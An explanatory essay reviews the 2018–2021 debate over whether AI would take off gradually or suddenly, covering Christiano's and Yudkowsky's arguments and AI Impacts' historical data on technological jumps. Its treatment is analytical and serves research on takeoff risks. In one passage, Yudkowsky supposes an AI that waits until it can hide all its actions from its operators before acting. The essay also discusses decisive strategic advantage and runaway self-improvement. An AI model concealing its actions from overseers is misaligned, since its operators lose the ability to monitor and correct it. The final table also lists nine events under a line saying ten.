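# Predictions of gradual AI progress from 2018 to 2021, scored against what happened

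## What was predicted between 2018 and 2021, and by whom

In writing about artificial intelligence (AI) and its risks, a takeoff is the period in which AI's influence on the world grows from small to overwhelming. Between 2018 and 2021, Paul Christiano, Katja Grace, Ben Garfinkel and several others argued, with differing emphasis, that AI would pass through this period without large jumps and would visibly change the economy before becoming overwhelmingly powerful. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to write at length about AI as a threat to humanity, by contrast expected the economy to look much the same until one system suddenly outclassed everything around it. The disagreement was about progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people do, and toward the superintelligence that might follow.

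### Why the shape of a takeoff matters

Scott Alexander, a blogger who followed the dispute, explained in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022) why gradual and sudden takeoffs call for different preparations. In a gradual takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. Researchers can test systems slightly weaker than humans and see how they respond, and governments have time to act. In a sudden takeoff, most people may still think powerful AI is thirty years away on the day it arrives, and safety methods have to be ready beforehand, without trial and error. Several proposed safety methods also rely on weaker AI systems to supervise slightly stronger ones, which works only if the gap between one system and the next stays small.

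A jump could also put one project far ahead of all others. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* lists two outcomes that arguably need a large jump: one party gaining a decisive advantage over the rest of the world, and a single deployment on which everything depends. However, Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued from historical analogies that one project could gain such an advantage even if progress stayed gradual. If research is moving fast enough by then, a lead of a few months may give as much advantage as a lead of decades did in the past.

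*How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes*, an essay on an online forum, rates a slow takeoff as more likely overall to end well, but not as unambiguously safer. Alexander was cautious because, with many actors in the race, ordinary competition between companies and states would decide the outcome and nobody could steer it.

### Three meanings of "discontinuity"

People in this debate often mixed up three questions: whether progress would break from its trend, how steep the trend was, and how soon powerful AI would arrive. They variously used "discontinuity" to mean a break in the trend, very fast progress, or the early arrival of powerful AI. Answering one question doesn't settle the others. For example, progress could stay smooth and still reach AGI in five years, or it could break sharply from its trend but not until 2090.

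AI Impacts, the research group that Grace led, defined a discontinuity as a single advance that pushes some measure of progress substantially above what past progress would have suggested. It measured a discontinuity's size by the number of years the same improvement would have taken at the old rate. Its example is a 2007 jump in the strength of chess programs, equal to a little over five years of progress at the earlier pace. The group excluded first steps from zero, such as the production of the first Xootr scooter, because they count as infinitely many years of progress by this measure but are uninteresting.

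Progress without such jumps is continuous, but it can still be very fast. In 2014 generative adversarial networks, a type of image-making program, produced crude black-and-white faces; by late 2018 they produced nearly photographic ones. Each paper added modest improvements and more computing power to the one before, and no single project leapt far ahead. Alexander, in *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, compared this kind of change to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though every point is close in height to the points a millimetre away.

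Two other patterns resemble discontinuities. A rate change is a lasting change in the slope of a trend, with or without an initial jump. A threshold effect is a sudden change in results when a steadily improving quantity passes a level that matters for use. Alexander imagined an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Its rise from 5 to 15 leads only to a paper in a third-tier journal, but its rise from 66 to 200, at the same rate, changes society completely. Much of what Yudkowsky predicted is a threshold effect, so a smooth graph alone does not refute him.

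There was also some confusion about where to look for a jump. Grace, replying to *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, a set of remarks by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, explained that she meant one system doing much better than its predecessor. On that definition, a sudden improvement during a system's training matters only if the finished system outperforms the previous one. Soares and Yudkowsky thought the disagreement was about whether early AGI would improve because existing systems moved up their curves or because new systems arrived on much steeper ones.

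### The people and the texts

The gradualists were responding to an earlier view that the decisive jump would take hours or weeks. In a 2008 blog debate with Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would transform the world over decades, as industrialisation had, and would begin with uploaded human brains. Yudkowsky expected one AI to become far smarter than anything else within weeks or even hours. The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote at book length about sudden takeoff in *Superintelligence* (2014), where a "fast" takeoff carries AI from human level to far beyond it in minutes to days.

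Two replies came out a day apart. AI Impacts published its page on discontinuous progress on 23 February 2018 and last updated it on 26 May 2020. It reviewed the arguments for a jump near AGI, found none of them convincing, and left the question open. Grace (2018) announced the collection the next day in *Will AI see sudden progress?*. She wrote that many people who had thought about the matter gave a sudden takeoff substantial probability, "so I am probably missing things." Christiano (2018), then a safety researcher at OpenAI, made a bolder case in *Takeoff speeds*, published the same day as Grace's post. He made predictions about growth, investment and research, and most of the predictions that can be scored today are his.

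Garfinkel questioned whether AI would advance in jumps, but his doubts did not amount to a forecast of economic growth. In *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at a London effective altruism conference, Garfinkel (2018) described the standard disaster story, in which a single system makes a massive jump in ability, receives a simple goal, and pursues it past anything its designers intended. He said it was not clear that anyone should expect such jumps, and referred listeners to Grace and Christiano for the reasons. *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020), a long interview published in July 2020, covered Bostrom's argument, the image of AGI as a "brain in a box", and what smoother progress would imply. In a later question-and-answer session, *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel credited Christiano's essay with shifting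 opinion among people who worried about AI.

In 2019, Matthew Barnett clarified that continuous progress need not be slow and could still leave large gaps in power between countries or firms. In 2020, Sammy Martin pointed out that both camps expected very rapid progress once AI reached human level, but disagreed about what would happen before then.

The fullest debate was published in late 2021, when the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2021), where Yudkowsky worked, released a series of lightly edited chat logs. In the most important one, from 14 and 15 September, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) went through *Takeoff speeds* and then argued live. According to MIRI's summary, Christiano thought that models such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were already essentially AGI technology and needed only steady scaling over the coming decades. Yudkowsky thought that nobody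 yet knew how to build AGI, and that when somebody found out, AGI would probably come as a surprise and very quickly gain abilities that could save or destroy the world.

### What "slow takeoff" meant

Christiano's term "slow takeoff" has misled many readers. He meant that AI would have a larger effect on the world sooner, because weaker systems would already be transforming it before the strongest ones existed. He contrasted this with a world in which annual growth jumps from 3% to 3,000% with no period of 30% growth in between. He had in mind a gap of years between very powerful AI and incredibly powerful AI.

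Yudkowsky objected to the word "sooner". People who held the slow view expected the effects to come earlier relative to the arrival of superintelligence, but they also tended to expect superintelligence further off, so they usually expected the effects at a later date. He also rejected the figure of 3,000%. His main expectation was that growth would stay near 5% a year until everybody died.

Christiano accepted that AI would eventually improve itself at a runaway pace. He told Yudkowsky that once AI had doubled the speed of AI research, the next doubling might take another six months and the one after that three. But he thought this would follow a period of slower acceleration rather than begin suddenly, though he told Alexander that he still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

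### Four claims that can be checked

The capability claim is that measures people care about and work on will show no large discontinuity on the way to very powerful AI. AI Impacts argued more cautiously that nobody had given a convincing reason to expect more jumps in AI than in other technologies, where they are rare. Christiano made a stronger claim, telling Yudkowsky that whatever the decisive system could do, "there were earlier systems that could do practically the same thing." AI Impacts also said in advance that it would think further jumps near AGI more likely if recent AI progress turned out to contain even one substantial discontinuity on a measure that had been the focus of earlier effort.

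The economic prediction has the most exact wording. AI Impacts records Christiano's prediction that there will be a complete four-year period in which the world economy doubles before the first one-year period in which it doubles. He also predicted an eight-year doubling before a two-year one. At 2021 growth rates, doubling took about 25 years, so even the gradual scenario describes an economy unlike any that people alive today have known.

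Christiano made the investment claim in the 2018 essay: "I expect people to see AGI coming and to invest heavily." The claim also implies that decisive advances will come from crowded fields, where the easy gains are already gone. Yudkowsky and Christiano returned to this implication on 23 September 2021, in a later round of the conversations, and Christiano said that small ideas rarely have big effects without a lot of further work. He guessed that the world then spent around $10 billion a year on AI research and development, and that the figure would reach trillions before the end. He conceded that a leap from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year would bring his view closer to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky could accept that spending would reach trillions, but he thought the decisive prototype might still come from a thinly funded area outside most of that spending.

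The feedback claim concerns AI that improves AI. Christiano expected "AI that is mediocre at self-improvement" years before any system that was great at it. Years before a system could achieve runaway self-improvement in a day, he expected an earlier one that could do so in a month. He marked the middle stage by the point when people and AI together make progress twice as fast, measured across the whole field's output, including its real bottlenecks. He said he would have been wrong if human gatekeepers held the field back so firmly that this doubling could never occur. He made one exception, saying that a sudden takeoff was very likely if people refused to use AI in research and then one day changed their minds. Yudkowsky thought the mediocre stage might last a month or an hour.

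| Claim | What would count against it | Ready for a verdict in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | One advance worth more than about ten years of earlier progress, on a measure that people cared about and had already worked on | In part. Every advance so far is a test, but the claim covers the whole road to very powerful AI |
| Economic | World output doubles within one year, and no four-year doubling came first | No. Neither doubling has happened |
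| Investment | Very powerful AI comes out of a neglected field, or arrives before heavy spending does | In part. The spending is visible, and so are the origins of advances to date; the decisive advance still lies ahead |
| Feedback | AI goes from little use in AI research to outdoing the whole field within days or weeks | In part. Observers can look for the mediocre stage now, but cannot measure its length until something great at the work exists |

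Yudkowsky's predictions are harder to score. When Christiano proposed a bet on world output growing 10% in a year before any catastrophe, he noted that Yudkowsky could not win it until the catastrophe came. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI had clearly caused it, would sound much more like Christiano's forecast coming true, but said that his own view did not rule it out. He also would not be greatly troubled if the decisive technology began with no big jump on existing tasks and then scaled much faster on tasks that few people were watching. Christiano replied that if the two views predicted the same things until the end, Yudkowsky should not claim that events such as AlphaGo, the Go program that beat top professionals in 2016, had proved him right.

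## The arguments for gradual progress and the replies to them

Christiano's case for gradual progress starts from the observation that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to make than the thing itself. In *Takeoff speeds*, he argued that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one. That AI would be almost as useful, bringing almost as much economic growth and military power, so someone would pay to build it as soon as they could. He therefore expected weaker AI to change the world before anyone built the incredibly intelligent one.

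Christiano illustrated the last step with an example about investment. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone would have had good reason to raise half as much, train an AI that could transform the world but not take it over, and collect six months of "absurd profits". A company seeking a military victory would face the same problem, because a rival could have spent less money earlier, gained a large military advantage and taken that company's resources.

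The argument depends mostly on the claim that the slightly worse AI is almost as useful. In his reply, Yudkowsky accepted that a historian would always be able to find some precursor but denied that it would have had nearly as much effect. If he is right, the investment step fails too, because nobody profits from an AI that can do very little.

Yudkowsky argued that an earlier system with 19 of the 20 crucial ideas need not have 95% of the later system's ability. The world can also respond abruptly to a gradual change in ability. An AI that could hide only 95% of its actions from its operators would wait, because they would catch it, but one that was sure it could hide everything might act. Other improvements change little, such as designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day when approval takes years. He also expected self-improvement to behave like a nuclear pile, where a tiny change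 decides whether the reaction grows or dies out.

Yudkowsky also objected to the investment step, which assumes that developers can control the most powerful systems they know how to build and that investors know which research leads to AGI. He borrowed the investor Peter Thiel's idea of "secrets", valuable facts that people could discover but few have. In Christiano's picture, no one finds a secret path to AGI and spends $1 billion on it before anyone else has spent $100 million. Yudkowsky could imagine a world without such secrets, and chip manufacturing comes close to it, since many companies there invest heavily in small improvements. But he thought such conditions were unusual for a big technological advance, and even in chipmaking, TSMC had a lead over its competitors.

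### Humans and chimpanzees

People who expect a jump most often cite human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees split from a common ancestor only a few million years ago, and their brains still share most of their design. Yet only humans build nuclear power stations. If a small change to a brain once made that much difference, a small change to an AI might do the same.

Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness. A chimpanzee's survival depends very little on designing technology, doing science or accumulating culture, so evolution could have left out simple changes that would have made chimpanzees much better at these things. On the tasks that chimpanzees did evolve to do, humans are ahead by much less. Evolution also acts mainly on individuals, who gain little by passing knowledge to the next generation, even though their group gains enormously. AI developers,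 by contrast, are always trying to make their systems more useful, so Christiano expected usefulness to improve fairly steadily.

AI Impacts gave a similar answer and inferred that selecting animals for humanlike success could probably have produced creatures with chimpanzee-sized brains that were humanlike but somewhat less capable. The group also questioned whether individual intelligence explains the human lead at all. Language lets people share inventions, which may matter more than how clever any one person is.

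Yudkowsky agreed that evolution had not selected for usefulness but drew the opposite lesson. Evolution selected early humans for chipping handaxes and outwitting each other, and the same brains could also do nuclear physics, chemistry and metallurgy. Because natural selection adds only a few genes at a time, he argued, a few additions to something like a chimpanzee must have brought a very wide range of abilities all at once. He thought Christiano had found a reason to set aside human evolution, the most relevant example, and had then returned to smooth progress as the default without arguing for it. Yudkowsky wanted a model of how investment turns into ability, fitted to human evolution and then adjusted for AI.

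They also disagreed about what had changed in the brain. Christiano guessed that it was mostly the number of neurons, since brains had already been growing quickly among primates. Yudkowsky replied that, if so, bigger animals should have become intelligent first. An elephant's brain weighs three or four times as much as a human's, and a large dinosaur could have added brain tissue using a smaller share of its resources. He concluded that early humans must have had better mental "software", which made extra neurons worth the resources they used. Christiano pointed out that birds get a lot of intelligence from small brains that use few resources, and that primates never evolved anything as efficient, which shows that evolution does not adopt every physically possible improvement.

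If size explains most of the human lead, scaling up existing systems is a reasonable model of how AI will improve. Yudkowsky accepted that intelligence would be less frightening if this were true. AI Impacts argued that even if extra size did bring outsized gains, developers would already be using enormous amounts of hardware by the time they approached human-level AI. Progress would jump only if using more hardware suddenly became worthwhile.

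In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who also took part in the 2021 conversations, examined Christiano's answer. The answer works only if simple changes could have made chimpanzees much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers are unlikely to overlook comparable changes to their own systems. Ngo gave a 50% chance that such changes existed for chimpanzees or other animals, and a 30% chance that developers would continually pursue every simple but powerful improvement.

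One reason for doubt about chimpanzees is that culture may have been worth little to them. If each learner copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the expected length of a chain of learners is 1/(1 − *p*), counting the attempt that fails. Raising *p* from 90% to 95% doubles the length from 10 to 20. A modest improvement in memory or social skill could therefore make culture much more valuable, and an AI might cross a similar threshold. Ngo assigned probabilities to three possible main explanations for the absence of culture. He put 40% on culture being of little use to animals without humanlike general and social skills, 45% on evolution not selecting for it directly, which fits Christiano's answer best, and 15% on it being too complex for those animals to acquire.

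Ngo also doubted that AI developers are much better than evolution at spotting what they have missed. Someone who had never seen cultural learning would probably not have predicted how much it would help chimpanzees. AI researchers dismissed neural networks after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. A modern AI system gets most of its detailed design from an automatic training process that its developers understand poorly. Developers may not know how to specify the abilities they want, so they may train on whatever is easiest to measure and hope the skills carry over to other tasks, as happened with GPT-3. In that case, aiming for usefulness would do little to prevent a jump.

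The growth of computing power could make an overlooked idea more disruptive. If ideas and computing power substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power keeps progress smooth even when ideas arrive irregularly. But if each makes the other more valuable, an idea that arrives late has a larger effect because there is more computing power to use it with. Ngo thought AI had moved towards the second case, though he was very uncertain. He also noted that people can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so its economic value might rise fairly smoothly even if researchers had missed something important. Overall, he was left only slightly more inclined to expect a very fast takeoff.

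A later defence of Christiano's position relies on the cultural intelligence hypothesis from psychology. Chimpanzees come close to human infants in working memory and understanding simple physical systems, but they do much worse at imitation. According to the theory, early humans became much more capable than other apes because their ability to learn from others and their stock of shared knowledge reinforced each other. A language model has a huge stock of human writing available from the start of training, so the same process cannot suddenly begin. This is a good reason not to expect AI to repeat the sudden jump in human ability, but it applies only to systems that learn mainly from human culture.

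### One missing insight

Another possibility is that AGI depends on a single insight, which Christiano called the "secret sauce". AI Impacts listed several reasons to suspect that intelligence is simple, including that it evolved fairly quickly and that playing Go might already require most of the mental operations used in other intellectual work. Deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, might already be the insight. In that case researchers would mainly need more computing power, which would normally lead to continuous progress. If they had not yet found the insight, its discovery could cause a jump.

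AI Impacts was not persuaded, because large discontinuities are rare even though people have invented many simple things. Christiano added that key insights had played a relatively small part in earlier AI applications. He asked people who expected a jump to name their best historical examples.

Yudkowsky named humans, fission weapons, the Wright brothers' aeroplane, AlphaGo and the transformer, the network design behind modern language models. He also named AlphaFold 2, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts protein shapes and performed far better than experts expected. Other researchers might have known its individual parts, but he thought only DeepMind knew how to put them together.

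Christiano accepted that a single trick can make an individual project work. For example, a neural network may hardly work until its developers learn about batch normalisation, a technique that makes training more stable. But he expected this to be rare for the best system in the world, because its developers would already have used the easy tricks. One reader of the 2018 essay suggested looking at new algorithms whose running time grows much more slowly as problems get larger. Christiano replied that he knew of no case with a significant economic effect. He said that one would change his view a little, and that it would change a lot if such cases were common.

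### Universality and copying

Some people expect the jump to come when AI crosses a universality threshold, the point at which a system could keep learning on its own until it reached any level of ability. Christiano argued that if universality is very useful, developers will aim for it early and accept a system that is slower or more expensive, so the first universal AI would be fairly weak. He thought it was wrong to picture early AI as a person with a handicap that gradually shrinks, and to expect a takeoff when the handicap disappears. He even suspected that people could already have built a universal AI in 2018, but that nobody had bothered because it would have been so slow.

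Yudkowsky found it "very plausibly true" that the first universal AI would have a less sophisticated design than a chimpanzee's brain. But he pointed out that this does not establish how soon the AI would become dangerous. Its developers might quickly give it 100 times as much computing power. It might also have skills that early humans lacked, since AI in 2021 could already write code and had quick access to enormous amounts of data. Christiano's economic claim required an AI general enough to double world output in four years but too limited to lead to something far more powerful in that time. Yudkowsky thought this was possible but saw no particular reason to expect it.

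Christiano also considered Yudkowsky's idea that understanding might suddenly "click", so that a brain selected for a few tasks could turn out to understand many unrelated ones. Yudkowsky gave a similar reply here, suggesting that many abilities had seemed to click at once between GPT-2 and GPT-3.

The ease of copying software could also cause a jump. Training an AI takes much more computing power than running it, so a developer who trained the first AGI could immediately run a huge number of copies. AI Impacts replied that almost every product is expensive to develop and cheap to reproduce. A new audio player can spread to millions of computers, but each copy replaces one that was only slightly worse. It is hard to see how copying could create a discontinuity, though it can magnify an existing one.

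Yudkowsky was more concerned with what developers could do to a single system. Nobody can make a human brain 100 times larger, but the developers of a working artificial brain could add 100 times as many processors and perhaps run some of its thoughts 10,000 times as fast. He was also unpersuaded by Christiano's reply that somebody else could train a slightly worse system first. He noted that evolution produced *Homo erectus* before it produced humans, and *Homo erectus* had nothing like the human effect on the world. The argument about copying therefore leads back to the central disagreement about whether the slightly worse system would already be doing most of the work.

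### Slow adoption and full automation

Businesses often take years to adopt a new technology, so weaker AI might have little effect before a much more powerful system arrives that can spread without help. Christiano replied that today's AI is slow to deploy and powerful AI will be fast, but between them there will be AI that takes an intermediate length of time.

Yudkowsky thought laws and institutions caused most of the delay. Flawless machine translation would not open national borders to foreign workers, and an AI that could build houses cheaply would still need permission to build them. Economic output might then barely change until an AI became powerful enough to ignore the rules.

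Christiano replied that housing and medicine would not be central to early growth. He expected AI to improve factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and semiconductors, and thought it improbable that every country would refuse. Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher also in the conversation, pointed out that Google already used machine learning to manage its computing and that programmers had begun using Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model. No regulator had stopped either use. Yudkowsky conceded that a great improvement by AI to the whole process of making chips would matter much more to a takeoff than the general growth he usually dismissed. Yudkowsky's objection is strong against the economic claim, since regulation could keep useful AI from raising measured output, but weaker against the claim about what the systems can do.

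Fully automating a process might also cause a jump if people were a bottleneck until then. Christiano expected that by that point people would add only modestly to the output, so removing them would not change much. Yudkowsky replied that this was not how cars replaced horses or how computers came to play Go without human help.

AI Impacts considered a related problem, which it called uneven skills. A self-driving car has to be good enough at every part of driving before it can replace a driver, and by then it may be far better than people at noticing bicycles. Bicycle safety could therefore improve suddenly when such cars become common. AI Impacts replied that one kind of process often replaces another, yet large discontinuities remain rare, and that new technology usually works alongside people before it replaces them.

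### Starting high

The case for gradual progress may have a gap, because the definition of a discontinuity excludes first steps from zero. AI Impacts called the argument based on this gap "starting high". The first roller coaster raised the number of roller coasters from zero to one, and the most joy anyone had got from a roller coaster from zero to some positive amount. The first aeroplane did not fly far or fast, but it was already 40 feet wide. AGI might similarly start at a high level on some measure that nobody had needed before. It would be an especially new kind of technology, and a poor but working version may not be possible.

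AI Impacts answered that an important new ability should also cause a jump in some broader measure with a longer history. For example, if AGI suddenly had a trait that could revolutionise the economy, people's ability to turn resources into profit would also suddenly improve. The group had not found an important technology that started at such a high level, though it said it had not searched for one specifically. It also noted that humans have general intelligence well below the theoretical best, so weaker versions of AGI must be possible.

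The answer depends on choosing a broad measure that captures what matters. Profit would be a poor measure if Yudkowsky is right that a dangerous AI might not be sold before it acts. A measure of what the system can do would be better, but researchers would have to know before the system arrived which abilities to test.

Garfinkel argued in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) that some of the confusion in this debate comes from combining claims that need separate support. He distinguished the "sudden emergence" of AGI from an "explosive aftermath" once it exists, which writers had often treated as if one depended on the other. The missing insight and the universality threshold are mostly arguments for sudden emergence, while copying and self-improvement are mostly arguments for an explosive aftermath. Someone who accepts that AGI could copy and improve itself very quickly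 still needs another reason to think it will appear without warning. Garfinkel thought sudden emergence was the less likely of the two.

### Precursors with little impact

Yudkowsky's most general objection was that a precursor with 95% of the technology may have less than 10% of the impact. He asked for an example of an earlier cryptocurrency with almost all of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. The Wright brothers' early prototypes could not make a powered flight at all, not even one 80% slower than the 1903 Flyer's. AlphaGo added only a few ideas to existing AI technology but was far better at Go than earlier programs.

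Bitcoin supports his point about precursors, since no earlier cryptocurrency had prepared people for it. But its impact grew gradually. It had almost no users when it began in 2009 and took about twelve years to reach a value of a trillion dollars, so people had plenty of time to notice it before it became important.

The Wright Flyer is a similar case. It made powered flight possible, but its longest flight in 1903 lasted less than a minute. Christiano said that aeroplanes had to improve a lot before they mattered economically, and that more people and money entered the field as they improved. He thought big inventions usually have small effects at first for this reason.

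AlphaGo is better evidence for a jump, because people had been measuring the strength of Go programs for decades. Christiano first argued that the version of AlphaGo that beat a European champion in 2015 was close to the earlier trend. He took the trend from a graph made in 2014, so it couldn't have been chosen to make AlphaGo look predictable. But he found that AlphaGo's successors were much further ahead of the trend. By DeepMind's figures, the best of them was about 3,200 points above the programs of 2012 on the Elo scale, which measures players' relative strength. At the previous rate of about 200 points a year, that gain would have taken 16 years. It took roughly five, which put the program 11 years ahead of the trend. After allowing for better hardware and ratings that self-play had probably inflated, he guessed the true lead was about ten years.

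This would make the jump from AlphaGo and its successors close to the size AI Impacts treated as a large discontinuity. Christiano thought the jump happened because very few people had worked on Go before DeepMind brought in a large team and much more computing power. That explanation is reasonable, but it makes AlphaGo evidence about a neglected field, which doesn't settle whether a field with billions of dollars in investment can jump in the same way.

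Christiano considered nuclear weapons the outer limit of what seemed plausible, but he pointed out that even they had taken the United States years and tens of billions of dollars to develop. He thought they would have needed a few more years and similar spending to greatly increase destruction per dollar. Yudkowsky replied that people can always find some measure that makes a great change look like business as usual.

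Yudkowsky was right that sharing most of a technology does not guarantee a similar impact. Christiano later said that he had no strong view about whether a precursor would contain 90% of the technology. He claimed that it would be able to do nearly the same things. Bitcoin and the Flyer do not refute this claim, because neither began with an enormous effect. AlphaGo comes closer to doing so, but its jump was in a game with little commercial value.

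### What recent trends could show

The two sides expected to see different things in the years before AGI. Christiano thought AI would move fairly slowly through the range of human ability on many tasks. He expected programmers to get "crappy coding assistants", then slightly better ones, which would greatly speed up programming before AI became overwhelmingly powerful. A system that jumped from useless to extremely valuable in a field with heavy investment would be evidence against his view.

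Yudkowsky expected world output to stay "on trend up until the world ends abruptly" because it depends on so many separate industries and bottlenecks that even a large improvement in one would not move the total very much. Ordinary economic growth therefore does not count against his view. Christiano also allowed for ordinary growth in the years before a takeoff, so it does not count strongly against Christiano's view either until AI becomes much more powerful.

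Christiano then asked whether graphs of AI performance would look different as systems approached Yudkowsky's "real core of generality". Yudkowsky asked in reply whether the invention of transformers had made such graphs jump. Christiano thought it had not, though he knew of few good graphs to check. A large jump would have been useful evidence for Yudkowsky's view, but smooth graphs could not rule out the decisive change he expected, because it might appear on tasks that few people were tracking. He also said he would be only mildly surprised if AI became very important over the next ten years without reaching AGI.

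Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made a more specific version of this argument in *Foom & Doom 1* in June 2025. He predicted that large language models would never become superintelligent. He expected the dangerous system to use a different and much more efficient learning method, closer to the one in the human brain. If so, smooth progress in language models would be very weak evidence of how suddenly that system would arrive.

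Byrnes believed that this method had a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody had discovered yet. His main evidence was the human cortex, the folded outer part of the brain, which he described as a mostly uniform learning system. The instructions for building a brain fit into a fairly small genome, and people with that one brain design invented farming, computers and rockets. He guessed that someone could eventually train a human-level AI of this kind on a single gaming processor. Once it did anything impressive that existing AI could not, he thought turning it into a superintelligence might take between zero and 30 person-years of research. *AI 2027*, a scenario that starts from language models, put the same step at millions of person-years.

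He accepted that people rarely overlook a hugely profitable technology they could have built years earlier. But he thought it did happen, and gave wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. Mathematicians also still had not proved the Riemann hypothesis after many years, despite a million-dollar prize. He thought a difficult discovery could still turn out to be simple in hindsight.

Readers who expected a slower takeoff replied that the new method would probably exist in weaker forms first. Developers could combine an early version with language models, so it might improve existing systems gradually before overtaking them. They would probably run it in large data centres long before it was efficient enough for a gaming processor. Evolution builds on small changes that are useful at the time, so the brain probably contains many improvements, each with some value of its own.

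Byrnes answered that a brainlike AI might have several useful parts and still do nothing beyond what language models could already do. It would then look impressive only when almost finished. Another reader compared this to copying a modern steam engine piece by piece. Engineers developed the engine through simpler working machines, but the copy might not run until it had its last piece.

Progress in language models can therefore support the capability claim for language models, which have attracted most of the investment, but it cannot rule out a jump to a different technology. Byrnes's view would be less plausible if language models reached superintelligence themselves, and he expected to find out "quite soon" whether they would. It would also be less plausible if a new, brainlike method first appeared as a modest improvement to language models and then took years of research to overtake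 them.

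## How to measure a jump in a technology

Between 2015 and 2020 AI Impacts measured technologies ranging from pyramids to particle accelerators against their earlier trends, as Christiano did with AlphaGo, because it wanted to know how often progress jumps. Its work suggests a procedure for checking whether an advance in AI was a jump:

1. Choose a measure that people cared about before the advance.
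2. Fit the trend up to the advance, leaving out the advance itself.
3. Divide the progress above the trend by the yearly rate, which gives the size of the jump in years.
4. Repeat the calculation with other reasonable trends and see whether the jump survives.
5. Ask whether the level jumped, the rate changed, or both.
6. Ask how much effort had already gone into improving the measure.

In a worked example from AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. A new invention takes it to 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the invention is a 95-year jump. In general, the size of a jump in years is (*new value* − *last value*) ÷ *yearly rate* − *years since the last value*. For an exponential trend, the same formula works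 on the logarithms of the values.

The formula subtracts the years that have passed, so a field that makes no progress for a century and then makes a century's worth at once shows no jump. AI Impacts calculated jumps only when it had at least two earlier data points, and it usually assumed that a trend was either a straight line or an exponential. When progress seemed to speed up, the researchers waited for a third point before starting a new trend.

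The researchers called a jump of ten to 100 years "moderate" and anything bigger "large". One of them then judged whether each jump was "robust", meaning that the earlier data were regular enough to make the new point clearly surprising. Only 20 of the 88 jumps of ten years or more passed this subjective test.

### Nuclear weapons and the first non-stop Atlantic flight

Nuclear weapons were an enormous jump in explosive power by weight, but perhaps no advance on another measure. Over about a thousand years, chemical explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. In 1945 an early nuclear bomb reached about 4,500 times the power of TNT. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* treats the earlier progress as exponential and finds a jump equal to about 7,000 years of progress at the previous rate. A straight line, or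 an exponential that leaves out early gunpowder, still gives more than 3,000 years, so the jump is large under each of these fits. In *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, Grace (2015) suggested a physical reason, which is that nuclear reactions involve about 100,000 times as much energy by mass as chemical ones, with nothing in between.

AI Impacts' rough cost figures give no sign that nuclear weapons suddenly made destruction cheaper. In 2014 dollars, one more early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. Including a share of the cost of the whole Manhattan Project raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison favors TNT because it leaves out the casing and everything else in a conventional bomb. Still, it fits Christiano's view that nuclear weapons needed more years and money before they greatly increased destruction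 per dollar. AI Impacts also noted that some theories of gradual progress predict smooth growth in cost-effectiveness much more strongly than smooth growth in power per kilogram.

The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic was a real jump in crossing speed, though its cause was gradual. In June 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland at about 106 knots, around four times the speed of the fastest liner. AI Impacts estimated that the jump was equal to 351 years of progress at the previous rate.

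Aeroplanes had become faster gradually, however. The Wright Flyer of 1903 could already reach about 30 miles an hour, roughly what the record-holding liner averaged in 1909. If it could have crossed the Atlantic at that speed, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships. But it could not fly the necessary 1,600 miles, so 16 years of faster aircraft made no difference to the Atlantic record until their range was long enough, and then all the improvement appeared at once. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) explains the jump as the result of steady progress in both speed and range, which makes it a threshold effect.

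Some threshold effects are predictable. A ballistic missile has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic, so the first one able to do it was certain to break the speed record by a wide margin. Grace thought that anyone following the speed of rockets could have forecast this. A jump in a measure of AI is therefore a reason to check whether some underlying measure had been rising steadily.

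### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts searched for jumps, so its results probably overstate how common they are. It gathered about ninety suggestions through online questions, personal contacts and a public appeal that, according to Discover Magazine, offered between $50 and $500 for a strong historical example. It then chose measures with usable data, which left 38 trends in about 21 areas. *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) describes the frequencies of jumps it found as a loose upper bound for similar technologies.

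Twenty of the 38 trends contained a jump of ten years or more. Ten events produced a robust jump of over a century.

| Event | Measure | Size in years |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second working transatlantic cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
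| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude of a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of travel across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental ballistic missile, 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | About 500 |
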